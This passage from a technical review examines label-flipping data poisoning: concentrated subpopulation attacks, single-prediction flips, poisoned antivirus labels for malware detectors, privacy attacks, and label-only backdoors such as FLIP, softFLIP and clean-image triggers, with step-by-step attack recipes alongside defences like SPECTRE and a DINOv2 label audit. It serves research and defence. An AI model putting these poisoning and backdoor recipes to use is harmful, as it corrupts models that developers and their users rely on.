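An attacker who doesn't care about overall accuracy can concentrate all the flipped labels in one group. Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples in two classes, and 200 of them form a group of similar inputs. Flipping 120 labels in that group changes 0.12% of the dataset's labels but 60% of the group's (the local share of wrong labels). If the group also makes up 0.2% of ordinary test data, getting the whole group wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

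If chance scattered the same 120 flips over the whole dataset, the group would contain 0.24 wrong labels on average. Deep networks tolerate scattered errors because the correct label stays the most common one among similar examples. Concentrated flips remove that protection. If the budget is a share $\varepsilon$ of the dataset and the group makes up a share $\gamma$, then

$$\text{local share} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

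With two classes, the wrong label outnumbers the correct one once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\gamma/2$, which takes 101 flips in the group of 200. By this calculation, attacking the smallest groups requires the fewest flips.

The calculation is exact for a learner that gives every member of a group the same answer, the majority label in that group. Automatic data cleaning can't protect such a learner, because a group with mostly wrong labels looks just like a group that belongs to the other class. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for attackers who add mislabelled examples, and *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proved a version for attackers who flip existing labels. Real networks also learn from neighbouring groups, so only experiments can show how closely they resemble this extreme case.

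### Finding a group that the network treats as one

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the training data but has a separate sample from the same source. For CIFAR-10, they gave the developer 25,000 images and the attacker another 25,000. The attacker can define groups by annotations such as age and race, or can train a stand-in network and sort the images into 100 clusters by the outputs of its last hidden layer. Each cluster then contains images that the network represents similarly.

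The attacker then picks a group and, instead of flipping existing labels, adds examples from that group, all with the same wrong label. The table shows the results when the attacker added as many mislabeled examples as the group had correct ones, so the local share of wrong labels was 50%. Each row is an average over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Data and model | Group size | Accuracy lost in the group | Accuracy lost elsewhere |
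|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 121 | 32.7 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned VGG-16 | 181 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace (faces), fine-tuned VGG-16 | 38 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB (film reviews), fine-tuned BERT | 136 | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |
| UCI Adult (income prediction), small network | 45 | 34.3 points | 1.4 points |

In the second row, about 181 added images, or 0.7% of the training set, were enough to make VGG-16, a large image network, fail on most of the group. But the attack was less precise than it looks from the percentages, because the last column covers far more images than the one before it. If the group makes up the same share of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the network made about 45 more errors inside the group and about 129 more outside it. Some of the added errors outside the group may be due to ordinary variation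 between training runs.

The table also shows only the five worst results out of 100 clusters, so a typical group lost less accuracy. Some groups were so small that the result depended on one or two test images. Among the annotated groups in UTKFace, for example, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. The largest drop among these groups was 40 points at all three poisoning budgets, which is what two errors in five photographs would produce.

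The attack reduced accuracy less for groups annotated by people than for clusters computed with a network. When the attacker added two wrong examples for each correct one on UCI Adult, the five worst-hit clusters lost 36.7 points on average and the five worst-hit annotated groups lost 19.5. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 lost 61.6 points when the clusters were computed with VGG-16 itself, but only 15.7 when they were computed with a ResNet-50. The attack therefore seems to work best on examples that the victim's own network represents as similar. No group fell to 0% accuracy, even with twice as many wrong labels as correct ones, so none of these networks simply predicted the most common label among similar examples.

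### Larger models bend further

Gupta and colleagues flipped existing labels, so their 1,626 poisoning experiments test label poisoning directly. They measured the attack by the ratio of flipped to unflipped labels in the group. At their usual ratio of 2, 67% of the group's labels were flipped.

The first experiment used artificial points in two dimensions. After the flips, the boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved, because correctly labelled points in nearby groups held it in place. A network with two layers and 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned group. This reverses the pattern in the disputed claim. A linear model is rigid, which makes it vulnerable to a single distant outlier but can protect a small group that has correctly labelled neighbours. A flexible network can predict a different label for the group than for its neighbours.

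Results on real data were similar. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, Gupta and colleagues flipped two thirds of the labels in a group of 314 harmless comments annotated "buddhist", then trained BERT models to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. BERT Tiny, the smallest model, lost 2 points of accuracy on the group, while BERT Medium lost 82. Averaged over all groups, the largest model's drop in accuracy exceeded the smallest model's by 45% on CivilComments, by 89% on UCI Adult and by 22% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. When they flipped only half of each group's labels, the difference on CelebA disappeared.

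The 82-point loss took about 210 flips, which contradicts the claim in the case of targeted attacks. The models are small by current standards, so expecting still larger ones to be more vulnerable would be extrapolation.

The smallest groups lost little, 4 points on average on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, even though attacking them takes the fewest wrong labels. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models did not generalise from so few wrong labels, which suggests that they memorised them one by one. Large groups lost a lot whatever the model, and a group of 5,541 comments lost 79 points on average. Model size made a great difference only in the middle range, which includes the group of 314.

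A group's size may not predict its vulnerability in other settings. According to Gupta and colleagues, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* found no link between the two for linear support vector machines on UCI Adult. Groups in that dataset differed widely in vulnerability even when the attacks could alter inputs as well as labels.

### Changing the answer for one person

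An attacker may care about a single prediction. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, built a search for the flips that would change one. They intended it as an audit, so that someone denied a loan, for example, could find out whether the decision depended on a few biased labels. The search works as follows:

1. Estimate how strongly each training label affects the prediction, using a linear regression in place of the network.
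2. Measure how similar each training example is to the person's record by comparing which of the network's units they activate.
3. Average the two scores and flip the highest-ranked labels, starting with one.
4. Retrain the network and check the prediction. If it hasn't changed, try other sets of highly ranked labels and gradually flip more, up to 0.1% of the dataset.

On four larger datasets of personal records, with 200 test cases each, the search changed between 9% and 22% of the predictions. Flipping randomly chosen labels, with the same number of attempts, changed between 2.5% and 7.5%. Retraining alone can change a borderline prediction, so the difference between the two results reflects the effect of choosing which labels to flip.

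The German dataset was small enough for Kim and colleagues to try every eligible flip, and they found that 38 of 182 predictions could be changed by a single flip. The networks were small feedforward ones, and for most predictions on the larger datasets, the search found no flips that changed the answer. The study counts any changed prediction, whether or not the original was correct.

### The case of the missing trucks

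In Dahme's traffic recordings, 48 flipped labels had a seemingly more dramatic effect, with a reported 95.7% truck-to-car success rate and no change in overall accuracy. The flipped labels are 0.5% of about 9,600 recordings. But the dataset has only about 260 trucks, about 182 of them in the training set, so the flips mislabeled 26% of the training trucks.

That is too low to explain the result. About 134 truck recordings, or 74%, still had the correct label. A network that learned the average label would become less sure about trucks but still call them trucks. The result would make more sense if trucks sounded so much like cars that the thousands of car recordings outweighed them, but then a network trained on correct labels should also have called many trucks cars. Dahme reports that it almost never did.

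A second problem is that the reported overall accuracy did not fall. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so turning 95.7% of them from right to wrong should have lowered it by about 2.6 points. The original network may already have misclassified most trucks, for instance as buses, in which case the attack replaced one wrong answer with another. Dahme doesn't report the original network's accuracy on trucks, only that it classified about 0% of them as cars. Chance gains in other classes could also have offset a drop in accuracy on trucks.

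Relabelling more trucks made no difference either; with 96 relabelled, the success rate was 94.9%. The test set was also small. In a variant that added a trigger, the success rate was 94.87%, which is exactly 37 out of 39 trucks. Dahme doesn't report two controls that would show whether the flips caused the failure. One is removing 48 trucks instead of relabelling them, and the other is flipping 48 labels at random across all classes. Gupta and colleagues' experiments are therefore much better evidence that concentrated flips work.

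### When antivirus programs supply the labels

Some malware detectors get their labels from outside services such as VirusTotal, which scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines. Anyone can submit a file, and some customers can download submitted files along with the engines' verdicts. An attacker can therefore get wrong labels into training data without access to the developer's systems.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, exploit a difference between antivirus engines and learned detectors. Antivirus engines rely heavily on specific known patterns, whereas a learned detector judges a file by its overall features. A small edit can change an engine's verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. The attacker submits the edited file and many slight variants of it. A detector trained on them learns the wrong answer for the original file.

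They simulated this with 241,070 Windows programs and 60 targets, 30 malware and 30 harmless. The labels came either from one engine, Microsoft Defender, or from thirteen engines combined, where a file counted as harmless only if no engine flagged it. The table shows the average share of targets that eight detectors misclassified.

| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Success, one engine | Success, thirteen engines |
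|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The 0.06% budget that the paper highlights covers one target, while the average success rates come from training sets with all 60 targets poisoned at once. Yang and colleagues also attacked one malicious and one harmless program separately. Each attack used 100 poisoned files, and all eight detectors misclassified the targeted program.

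Six of the eight detectors are neural networks. Two read raw bytes, two treat the file as an image, one reads instruction sequences and one analyses a graph of the program. With 100 poisoned files per target and one engine, the attack succeeded on at least 93% of targets for every detector, so using a deep network offered no protection. Their average performance on ordinary files hardly changed, as the F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 points.

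So few files could do this because almost every label near each target was wrong. The 60 targets came from the test data, so the training set contained their mislabelled near-copies but not the correctly labelled originals. A widely known file might be harder to attack if the training set contained many similar files with correct labels.

The attacker edits and adds files to make the labeller make mistakes, so this isn't pure label poisoning. The simulation also assumes that the developer collects those files. On the real VirusTotal, the edits raised the average number of engines that flagged a harmless program from 0 to 25.9, well above the threshold of about 10 that dataset builders commonly use. For malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a harmless label. In these tests, Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker can get harmless software labelled malicious,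 but they didn't show that an attacker can get malware labelled harmless.

### Wrong labels that expose private data

An attacker can also use wrong labels to learn who is in the training data, rather than to cause a particular mistake. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues used mislabelled copies of a record to strengthen membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether that record was in the training set.

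Suppose an attacker has a copy of a patient's record and wants to know whether a hospital trained a model on it. An accurate model may classify the record correctly either way, so its answer reveals little. The attacker therefore adds four copies to the training data, all with the same wrong label. If the real record is absent, all the labels for it are wrong, and a network that fits them gives the true label a probability near 0. If the real record is present, one label in five is right, and the best fit gives the true label a probability of 20%. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can tell these cases apart.

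Here the network's ability to fit individual labels causes the harm, even if the wrong labels affect no other prediction. *Truth Serum* also includes formal attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, so the weakness isn't limited to deep networks. Like the attacks of Jagielski and Yang, the *Truth Serum* attack adds examples instead of flipping labels already in the dataset.

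### What checks by class or group would find

Reporting accuracy separately for each class would expose an attack that makes a network label nearly all trucks as cars, if the developer knows how accurate an unpoisoned model is on trucks. The developer also needs enough test trucks. With 39 of them and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about 6 points, so a collapse would be obvious, but a 10-point loss could be mistaken for chance.

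The test labels must also come from a source that the attacker can't influence. If a malware detector's training and test labels come from the same antivirus engines, a detector that has learned the engines' mistakes will still score well on the test.

A large drop in accuracy for a small group can barely change the accuracy of its class. The poisoned CIFAR-10 groups in the VGG-16 experiment had about 181 members, while each class had roughly 2,500 training images. If such a group lies within one class, a 61.6-point drop in the group's accuracy lowers the class's accuracy by only about 4.5 points. Checking accuracy by age, race or topic helps if the attacker chose a group along those lines, but the clusters that Jagielski and colleagues found in UTKFace only partly matched such categories. One consisted mainly of older white men.

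Automatic filters have trouble for the reason the proof gives. Many of them discard examples with a high loss. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a group with 20 correct examples and 30 poisoned ones. The model fits the poisoned majority, so the correct examples have the high loss, and removing them makes the damage worse. On UTKFace, the same filter cut one group's accuracy loss from 48 percentage points to zero but raised another's from 24 to 26, even though it was given the exact number of examples the attacker had added. The six defences that Yang and colleagues tried lowered the attack's success with thirteen engines from 92% to between 82% and 87%.

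Inspecting labels by hand works better if the developer samples within groups. In the example with 100,000 training examples, a developer who checks 500 labels at random has a 55% chance of finding none of the 120 flips. At the 3.3% error rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for test sets, the same sample would contain about 16 ordinary mistakes, so one or two flips would hardly stand out. But ten labels sampled from the poisoned group would include about six wrong ones. The developer can find groups to sample by clustering the training data using the network's last hidden layer, as the attacker does.

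Checks of this kind don't protect a single target. One misclassified program among the roughly 48,000 test files in Yang and colleagues' experiment would not show up in any group's accuracy, and an attack on privacy can succeed without lowering accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate files in the training data and limiting how many can come from the same original. That would reduce how many wrong labels an attacker can place around one target, but wouldn't help when a single flip is enough, as it was for about a fifth of the predictions in the German dataset.

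## Can changed labels alone plant a backdoor?

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker alters training images as well as labels, for example by stamping a small patch on pictures of trucks and labeling them "deer". The patch then predicts "deer" better than anything else in those pictures, so the network learns to rely on it. An attacker who can change only labels can't add the patch to the training images, so it is hard to see how the network could learn to react to it. Jha and colleagues note that people therefore considered models trained on clean images safe from backdoors.

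The FLIP attack (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison) starts with a network trained on images with the trigger. It then looks for labels that make training on ordinary images change a new network's parameters in the same way.

### Copying the path of a backdoored network

1. Train an "expert" network on data with an ordinary backdoor. For CIFAR-10, the attacker adds a copy of each of the 5,000 training trucks, with the trigger on it and the label "deer". Save the network's parameters at regular points during the first 20 epochs.
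2. Pick one of the saved points, $\theta_k$, and take two separate training steps from it. The first uses a batch that includes triggered trucks and ends at $\theta_{k+1}$. The second uses the same batch without the trigger and with adjustable labels, and ends at $\phi_{k+1}$.
3. Adjust the labels to reduce the distance between the two end points, relative to the length of the expert's step:
$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$
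Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other saved points and batches.
4. The labels are now probabilities spread over the classes. For each image, subtract the score of the true class from the score of the strongest wrong class. Flip the images with the largest differences to that wrong class until the budget runs out.

This technique, called trajectory matching, comes from research on dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small one that produces a similar model. It makes the bilevel problem manageable because the attacker only has to look one training step ahead, instead of through the tens of thousands of steps in the victim's training. If the two steps always matched exactly, a new network with the same starting parameters would turn into the expert and have the same backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, and rounding the labels makes the match worse, so only experiments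 can show whether enough of the backdoor survives.

Jha and colleagues estimate that the attack needs just under an hour on a single graphics processor to produce one expert and one set of labels.

### How ordinary images can teach a trigger

A simplified model of the last layer shows why this can work. Let $h_i$ be the network's hidden features for image $i$, and let $w_c$ be the weights that turn those features into a score for class $c$. A training step on a batch of $B$ images with learning rate $\eta$ changes these weights by

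$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} (z_{i,c}-p_{i,c})\,h_i,$$

where $z_{i,c}$ is the label's value for class $c$ and $p_{i,c}$ is the predicted probability. The images determine the vectors $h_i$, and the labels determine how much of each vector goes into the sum. With thousands of images to combine, the attacker can push the weights in many directions, including some that no single image shows clearly.

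Suppose the trigger is a pattern of faint stripes that shifts an image's features by a vector $t$. The stripes move the prediction towards "deer" if they raise the deer score more than the truck score. Some ordinary trucks, perhaps those with slatted trailers, slightly resemble the stripes, so their feature vectors $h_i$ have a dot product $h_i^\top t$ a little above zero. Relabelling those trucks "deer" moves the deer weights towards $t$ during training. It also moves them towards ordinary truck features, but thousands of correctly labelled trucks counteract that. At test time, the full trigger is much stronger than the traces in any training image, so a modest weight on it can change the prediction.

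Correct labels can't easily override this rule. Networks tolerate random label errors because correctly labeled images outnumber similar mislabeled ones, but no training image contains the full trigger, so there are no correctly labeled examples to counter the rule.

The attack depends on images that resemble the trigger in the network's learned features rather than in their pixels. When Jha and colleagues relabelled the 1,000 trucks whose pixels were most similar to the trigger, the attack succeeded on 17.9% of triggered trucks, compared with 16.2% for 1,000 random trucks and 99.4% for FLIP. Labels produced using an expert with random parameters reached only 12.1%, but those produced using an expert trained for one epoch reached 85.0%. The features that FLIP exploits therefore appear very early in training.

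With 5,000 flips, the two simple methods reached about 95%. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks, so the attacker had presumably relabelled all of them. Clean accuracy fell to about 83%, as happens when a network misclassifies a whole class whether or not the trigger is present.

FLIP also flips labels mostly in the class under attack, although the method doesn't require this. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 relabeled images were trucks, about 26% of all trucks in the training set, and that 1,209 of the new labels were "deer".

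### How well FLIP works

The main result comes from flipping 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. Clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%, a relative loss of 1.8%. The table shows how the attack's success rate changed with the number of flipped labels, the network and the trigger. The wave is a faint pattern over the whole image, the patches are small black-and-white squares in all four corners, and the last trigger changes three pixels. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

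| Dataset, network and trigger | Success, 300 flips | Success, 500 flips | Success, 1,500 flips | Clean accuracy lost, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, wave | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.8% | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, patches | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32, three pixels | 6.0% | 10.8% | 29.9% | 3.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, wave | 32.2% | 49.0% | 82.4% | 1.9 points |
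| CIFAR-10, VGG-19, wave | 9.2% | 21.4% | 69.5% | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32, wave | 24.7% | 45.4% | 95.2% | 2.3 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18, wave | 31.6% | 56.0% | 57.0% | 0.7 points |

Changing 0.6% of the labels was enough to plant a backdoor triggered by the corner patches, but changing even 3% did little when the trigger was three altered pixels, perhaps because ordinary images contain hardly anything that resembles such a small change. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack's success rate stopped rising after 500 label flips. The attacked class, tarantulas, has only 500 training images, so the attacker may have run out of useful ones.

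Most of these runs attack a single class. When Jha and colleagues designed the labels to work on triggered images of every class, the attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time with 1,500 flipped labels.

The losses in clean accuracy are small overall but may be concentrated in one class. If the 2.5 points in the first row came entirely from trucks, the network would misclassify an extra quarter of the ordinary trucks. A developer who checked accuracy by class would notice that.

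The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network. With 1,500 flips, labels designed on a ResNet-32 reached 98.0% on a ResNet-18, more than labels designed on a ResNet-18 did. On a VGG-19 they reached 63.0%, slightly less than labels designed on a VGG-19. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, did not stop the attack.

The share of training images the attacker can see matters more. The attack's success rate was 92.4% when the attacker saw 60% of the training set, 74.1% with 40%, and 21.8% with 20%. A labelling company could get enough access more easily than a single crowd worker.

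Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for FLIP in a later paper, *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. They call it highly sensitive to the victim's architecture and report that, in their tests, it worked only on the two CIFAR datasets, where it lowered clean accuracy by more than five points. However, they were comparing FLIP with their own attack, and they targeted all classes at once. Dey and Islam's independent rerun was closer to the original result, with a loss of about three points on CIFAR-10. But it used the same architecture for attacker and victim, so it doesn't show how well the labels transfer to a different one.

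### A dishonest teacher

Developers have used knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions, as a defence against backdoors. Jha and colleagues trained a student on the predictions that a teacher with an ordinary backdoor made for clean images. The teacher gave the attacker's answer on 99.9% of triggered images, but the student did so on only 0.2%. The teacher behaves normally on clean images, so its predictions for them contain almost no information about the trigger.

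A teacher can plant a backdoor in a student by supplying labels designed for the purpose. softFLIP, a variant of the attack, keeps the probabilities from step 3 instead of rounding them, then mixes them with the true label. In a test with a ResNet-18 and the wave trigger, the mix was 80% true label and 20% designed probabilities. The student gave the attacker's answer on 86.1% of triggered images, and its clean accuracy was 93.67%, compared with 94.09% after training on correct labels. With a ResNet-32 and the corner patches, the attack succeeded every time even when the true label had a weight of 90%.

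Every label still gives the correct class the highest probability, so a developer who checks only the top class would find no errors. The flip budget doesn't apply either, because the attacker changes all the labels slightly but flips none of them.

The method computes labels for particular images. The attacker therefore has to know which images the student will train on, or build a teacher that gives similar labels on images outside its own training set. The experiment supplied the labels directly, so it doesn't show how hard such a teacher would be to build.

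### Using a trigger that is already in the data

An attacker who can choose the trigger has an easier option. They can pick something that already occurs in the training images and relabel the images that contain it. Researchers call this a clean-image backdoor, a term that also covers FLIP.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, planted a backdoor by changing only the labels used to train multi-label models, which list everything they recognise in a picture. The trigger is a combination of categories, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in the same scene. The attacker finds the training images with all three and edits their labels. Deleting "traffic light" teaches the model to overlook the light in such scenes, and adding "truck" teaches it to report a truck that isn't there. The attack succeeded on up to 98.2% of images with the trigger. Mean average precision,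 a standard measure of how reliably a model recognises the categories, fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

In one test, Chen and colleagues poisoned 280 images, about 0.35% of the training set of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The attack succeeded less often as the trigger grew from two categories to six. This is probably because a long combination contains many shorter ones, and images with only some of the categories keep their correct labels, which makes the rule harder to learn.

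The overall score can hide damage to one category. When Xu and colleagues reran this attack with 5% of the data poisoned, the overall score stayed above 91%, but the score for the attacked category was only about 73% to 75%.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) objects that this is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker has to find or stage a suitable scene and can't add the trigger to any image they choose. Its own attack works on ordinary single-label classifiers. The attacker computes a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom-right corner of every training image and relabels the 5% with the highest sums. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes that corner of a new image to raise its sum. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 gave the label the attacker wanted on 89.9% of the test images that already had a high sum, but on only 48.2% of the images the attacker had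 altered. The paper warns that data augmentation could disrupt the trigger.

Unlike artificial triggers, natural ones also appear in ordinary images, where they cause errors. If about 5% of ordinary test images contain the trigger and the network misclassifies nine tenths of those, it loses roughly four points of clean accuracy before anyone uses the backdoor. The attacker therefore wants a trigger that is rare in ordinary images but that a network learns from very few examples.

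Xu and colleagues search for such a trigger with a generative network. The generator makes two versions of each image, and a second network, the recogniser, learns to tell them apart. A third network pushes the generator to produce realistic images, so the two versions should differ in a way that occurs naturally, such as a shift in background colour. All three networks also receive the image's true class, which encourages them to find a difference within classes rather than between them. The attacker uses the recogniser to score the real training images and relabels the highest-scoring ones. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker runs a new image through the generator.

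With this method, relabelling 45 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.1% of those outside the target class, gave a success rate of 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, relabelling the same share gave 45.9%, and relabelling 1% gave 96.7%. An attacker who could see only a tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 90.3%, compared with 20.4% for FLIP in the same test.

The comparison with FLIP is not entirely fair, because FLIP has to work with a trigger fixed in advance, such as a patch that could be a sticker in the real world, while Xu and colleagues' attacker can use whatever trigger the data make easy. In their experiments, the attacker also has to process every image with a neural network and supply its true class, which is possible for an uploaded file but hard for an object in front of a camera.

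### Does it work on ImageNet?

FLIP's largest test was Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 training images, where it succeeded a little over half the time. Xu and colleagues included ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They report that flipping at most 0.5% of the labels outside the target class gave success rates of at least 90% on all six of their datasets and lowered clean accuracy by no more than one point.

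On ImageNet-1K, 0.5% is about 6,400 labels. This is strong evidence that a large dataset alone does not protect a network from label-only backdoors. However, the evidence comes from one research group and applies only to a trigger that the attacker was free to choose. Neither paper includes tests on datasets of hundreds of millions of images, so any claim about datasets that large is extrapolation.

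### Can a defender find the flipped labels?

The defender's one advantage is that the images are untouched, so a truck labelled "deer" still looks like a truck. Many defences train a network on the suspect data and look for unusual groups in its hidden features, rather than using this mismatch directly. Jha and colleagues tried three such defences against FLIP and recommend that developers use SPECTRE, which uses statistics designed to tolerate outliers. It cut the success rate of the wave trigger at 1,500 flips to 1.7%, while the other two defences failed against the wave and patch triggers.

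With their audit, Dey and Islam examine what that protection costs and whether a different set of features would work better. A network trained on poisoned labels has adapted its features to fit them, so flipped images drift towards their false class and become harder to spot. The audit instead uses DINOv2, a public image network that learned from pictures without labels and stays frozen. It ranks every training label by how much better the image fits another class. If $f_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, $\tilde y_i$ its label and $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of images labelled $c$, the score is

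$$\max_c\; f_i^\top \mu_c \;-\; f_i^\top \mu_{\tilde y_i}.$$

A score of zero means the image fits its own label best. Images with flipped labels distort the class averages, so the audit drops the 20% of images in each class that are farthest from the class average, then recomputes the averages.

To isolate the effect of the features, Dey and Islam ran a simpler check on several sets of them, counting how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They measured the chance that a flipped label ranks as more suspicious than a correct one, which is 50% for random guessing. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, it was 54.6% with the poisoned network's features and 96.7% with DINOv2's. Features from the same architecture trained on correct labels gave 99.5%, so the poisoned labels, rather than the architecture, had spoiled the features.

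A good ranking of suspicious images doesn't guarantee a safe model, so Dey and Islam deleted the most suspicious ones and retrained the network on the rest. All attacks used 1,500 label flips and the wave trigger, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
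| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

To find 90% of the flipped labels in the truck attack, the audit deleted 1,419 images, only 69 of them correctly labelled. SPECTRE deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images to find the same share. In the dog-and-cat attack, the audit deleted 2,082 correctly labelled images. Choosing these cut-offs requires knowing which labels are wrong. Dey and Islam report that, with a cut-off a real defender could set, the audit caught 91.3% of the flipped labels in the truck attack and 67.7% in the dog-and-cat attack.

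The audit is also faster. Running DINOv2 over the dataset adds about 8% to the time of one training run, whereas SPECTRE needs an extra training run to produce the features it examines.

Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, ranked the flips in the dog attack slightly better than the audit by the measure above (95.9% against 95.1%). But after each method deleted the same number of images and the model was retrained, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the audit. The measure covers the whole ranking, while deletion removes only the images at the top, where the audit had placed more of the flips. The remaining flips can also be enough for a backdoor, since FLIP reached a 54.9% success rate with only 300 flips in Jha and colleagues' tests.

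Two other attacks, one on cars and trucks and one on cats and dogs, also kept a success rate of about 24% after the audit. Before running any attacks, Dey and Islam had counted how many images of the source class could take the false label without disagreeing with most of their neighbours. The count was zero for trucks labelled "deer" and between 72 and 265 for the other three pairs. The attack disappeared only where the count was zero, but they tested just one such pair.

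An attacker who knows about the audit can choose flips that it won't detect. When Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's scoring code, the audit found only 1.4% of the flips in the dog attack. But the hidden flips were less effective. They worked less than 30% of the time even without a defence, and deletion lowered the success rate by only four or five points, to between about 14% and 24%. This attacker only chose which labels to flip, and one who redesigned the attack around the audit might do better.

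All of these tests used CIFAR-10, one architecture and a budget of 3%. DINOv2's features separate CIFAR-10's classes well, giving 96.3% accuracy with only a nearest-neighbour classifier. They might separate the classes in medical scans or satellite images less clearly, and the audit would then miss more flipped labels.

Dey and Islam tested the audit only on FLIP's labels. Xu and colleagues tried nine other defences against their own attack on CIFAR-10, and only one brought its success rate below 70%. Five training methods designed for noisy labels, including DivideMix, also failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that these methods are built for random errors, while the attack's flips follow a consistent rule. The images with flipped labels still show their original class, so an audit with frozen features might find them. But the attack can use as few as 45 flipped labels, and the audit would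 then have to rank nearly all of them near the top of a list of 50,000.

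## Does the danger return when labels are few or only a last layer is trained?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples. Many developers now start from a pretrained model and need far fewer labels. They train a linear classifier on its frozen features, fine-tune it on a small dataset, or leave it unchanged and put labelled examples in its input. A linear classifier on frozen features is a convex learner, like a support vector machine (SVM), so the attacks on SVMs could work on it too. The harm they do depends largely on how the pretrained model arranges the inputs in feature space.

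### Frozen features make the best flips easy to find

The frozen part of the network, the extractor, turns each input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $d$ features. Suppose the two classes have the labels $+1$ and $-1$, and the developer trains the linear layer with squared loss and a penalty $\rho$ on large weights. The trained layer then gives a new input the score

$$f(x) = \phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+\rho I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(x)\,y_i,$$

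where the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the training inputs. The weights $a_i(x)$ depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Flipping $y_i$ therefore changes the score by exactly $-2a_i(x)y_i$, whatever other labels the attacker flips. To turn one prediction from $+1$ into $-1$, the attacker sorts the labels by $a_i(x)y_i$ and flips those at the top. This doesn't work for a network trained from scratch, because its labels also shape its features.

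With cross-entropy or hinge loss, the effects no longer add up exactly, but the attacker can still estimate them with little compute. A two-class layer on 768 features has 769 parameters, so its matrix of second derivatives has fewer than 600,000 entries, a tiny fraction of the number for a whole network. Many feature extractors are also public, so an attacker who has the training inputs can compute the same features as the developer.

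### What good features change about leverage

Even the best flips may do little harm. A label's leverage, $h_i = a_i(x_i)$, is its weight in the score of its own input. The leverages of all the labels add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{s_j}{s_j+\rho},$$

where $s_j$ measures how strong the training features are along the $j$-th direction. Without a penalty, the total is $d$ as long as there are enough labels. With 768 features, the average leverage is then about 0.04 for 20,000 labels but 0.77 for 1,000. At 0.77, each label nearly dictates the answer for its own input and for new inputs very close to it.

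Good features reduce the total leverage. If the extractor places each of two classes in a tight cluster, only about two directions are strong. The penalty suppresses the rest, and the total falls from 768 to about 2. Each label then counts about as much as the others in its cluster, so no single point can drag the boundary the way the outlier did in the hinge-loss example.

But good features don't protect a cluster in which most labels are wrong. With ten classes and ten labels per class, six flips, or 6% of the labels, are enough to give one class a wrong majority. Features also offer little protection where the extractor mixes two classes together, or where an unusual input lies far from all the others.

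Random errors are also more dangerous when there are few labels. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels is wrong about 6% of the time, while the majority of 51 is almost never wrong.

### Fine-tuning RoBERTa on wrongly labelled film reviews

Bal and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training a classifier on extracted features, using IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. They fine-tuned all of RoBERTa for three epochs on 20,000 reviews, and trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on 768 features from RoBERTa's last layer. To choose which labels to flip, they used a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the correct labels to find the reviews whose loss was most sensitive to small changes in the input.

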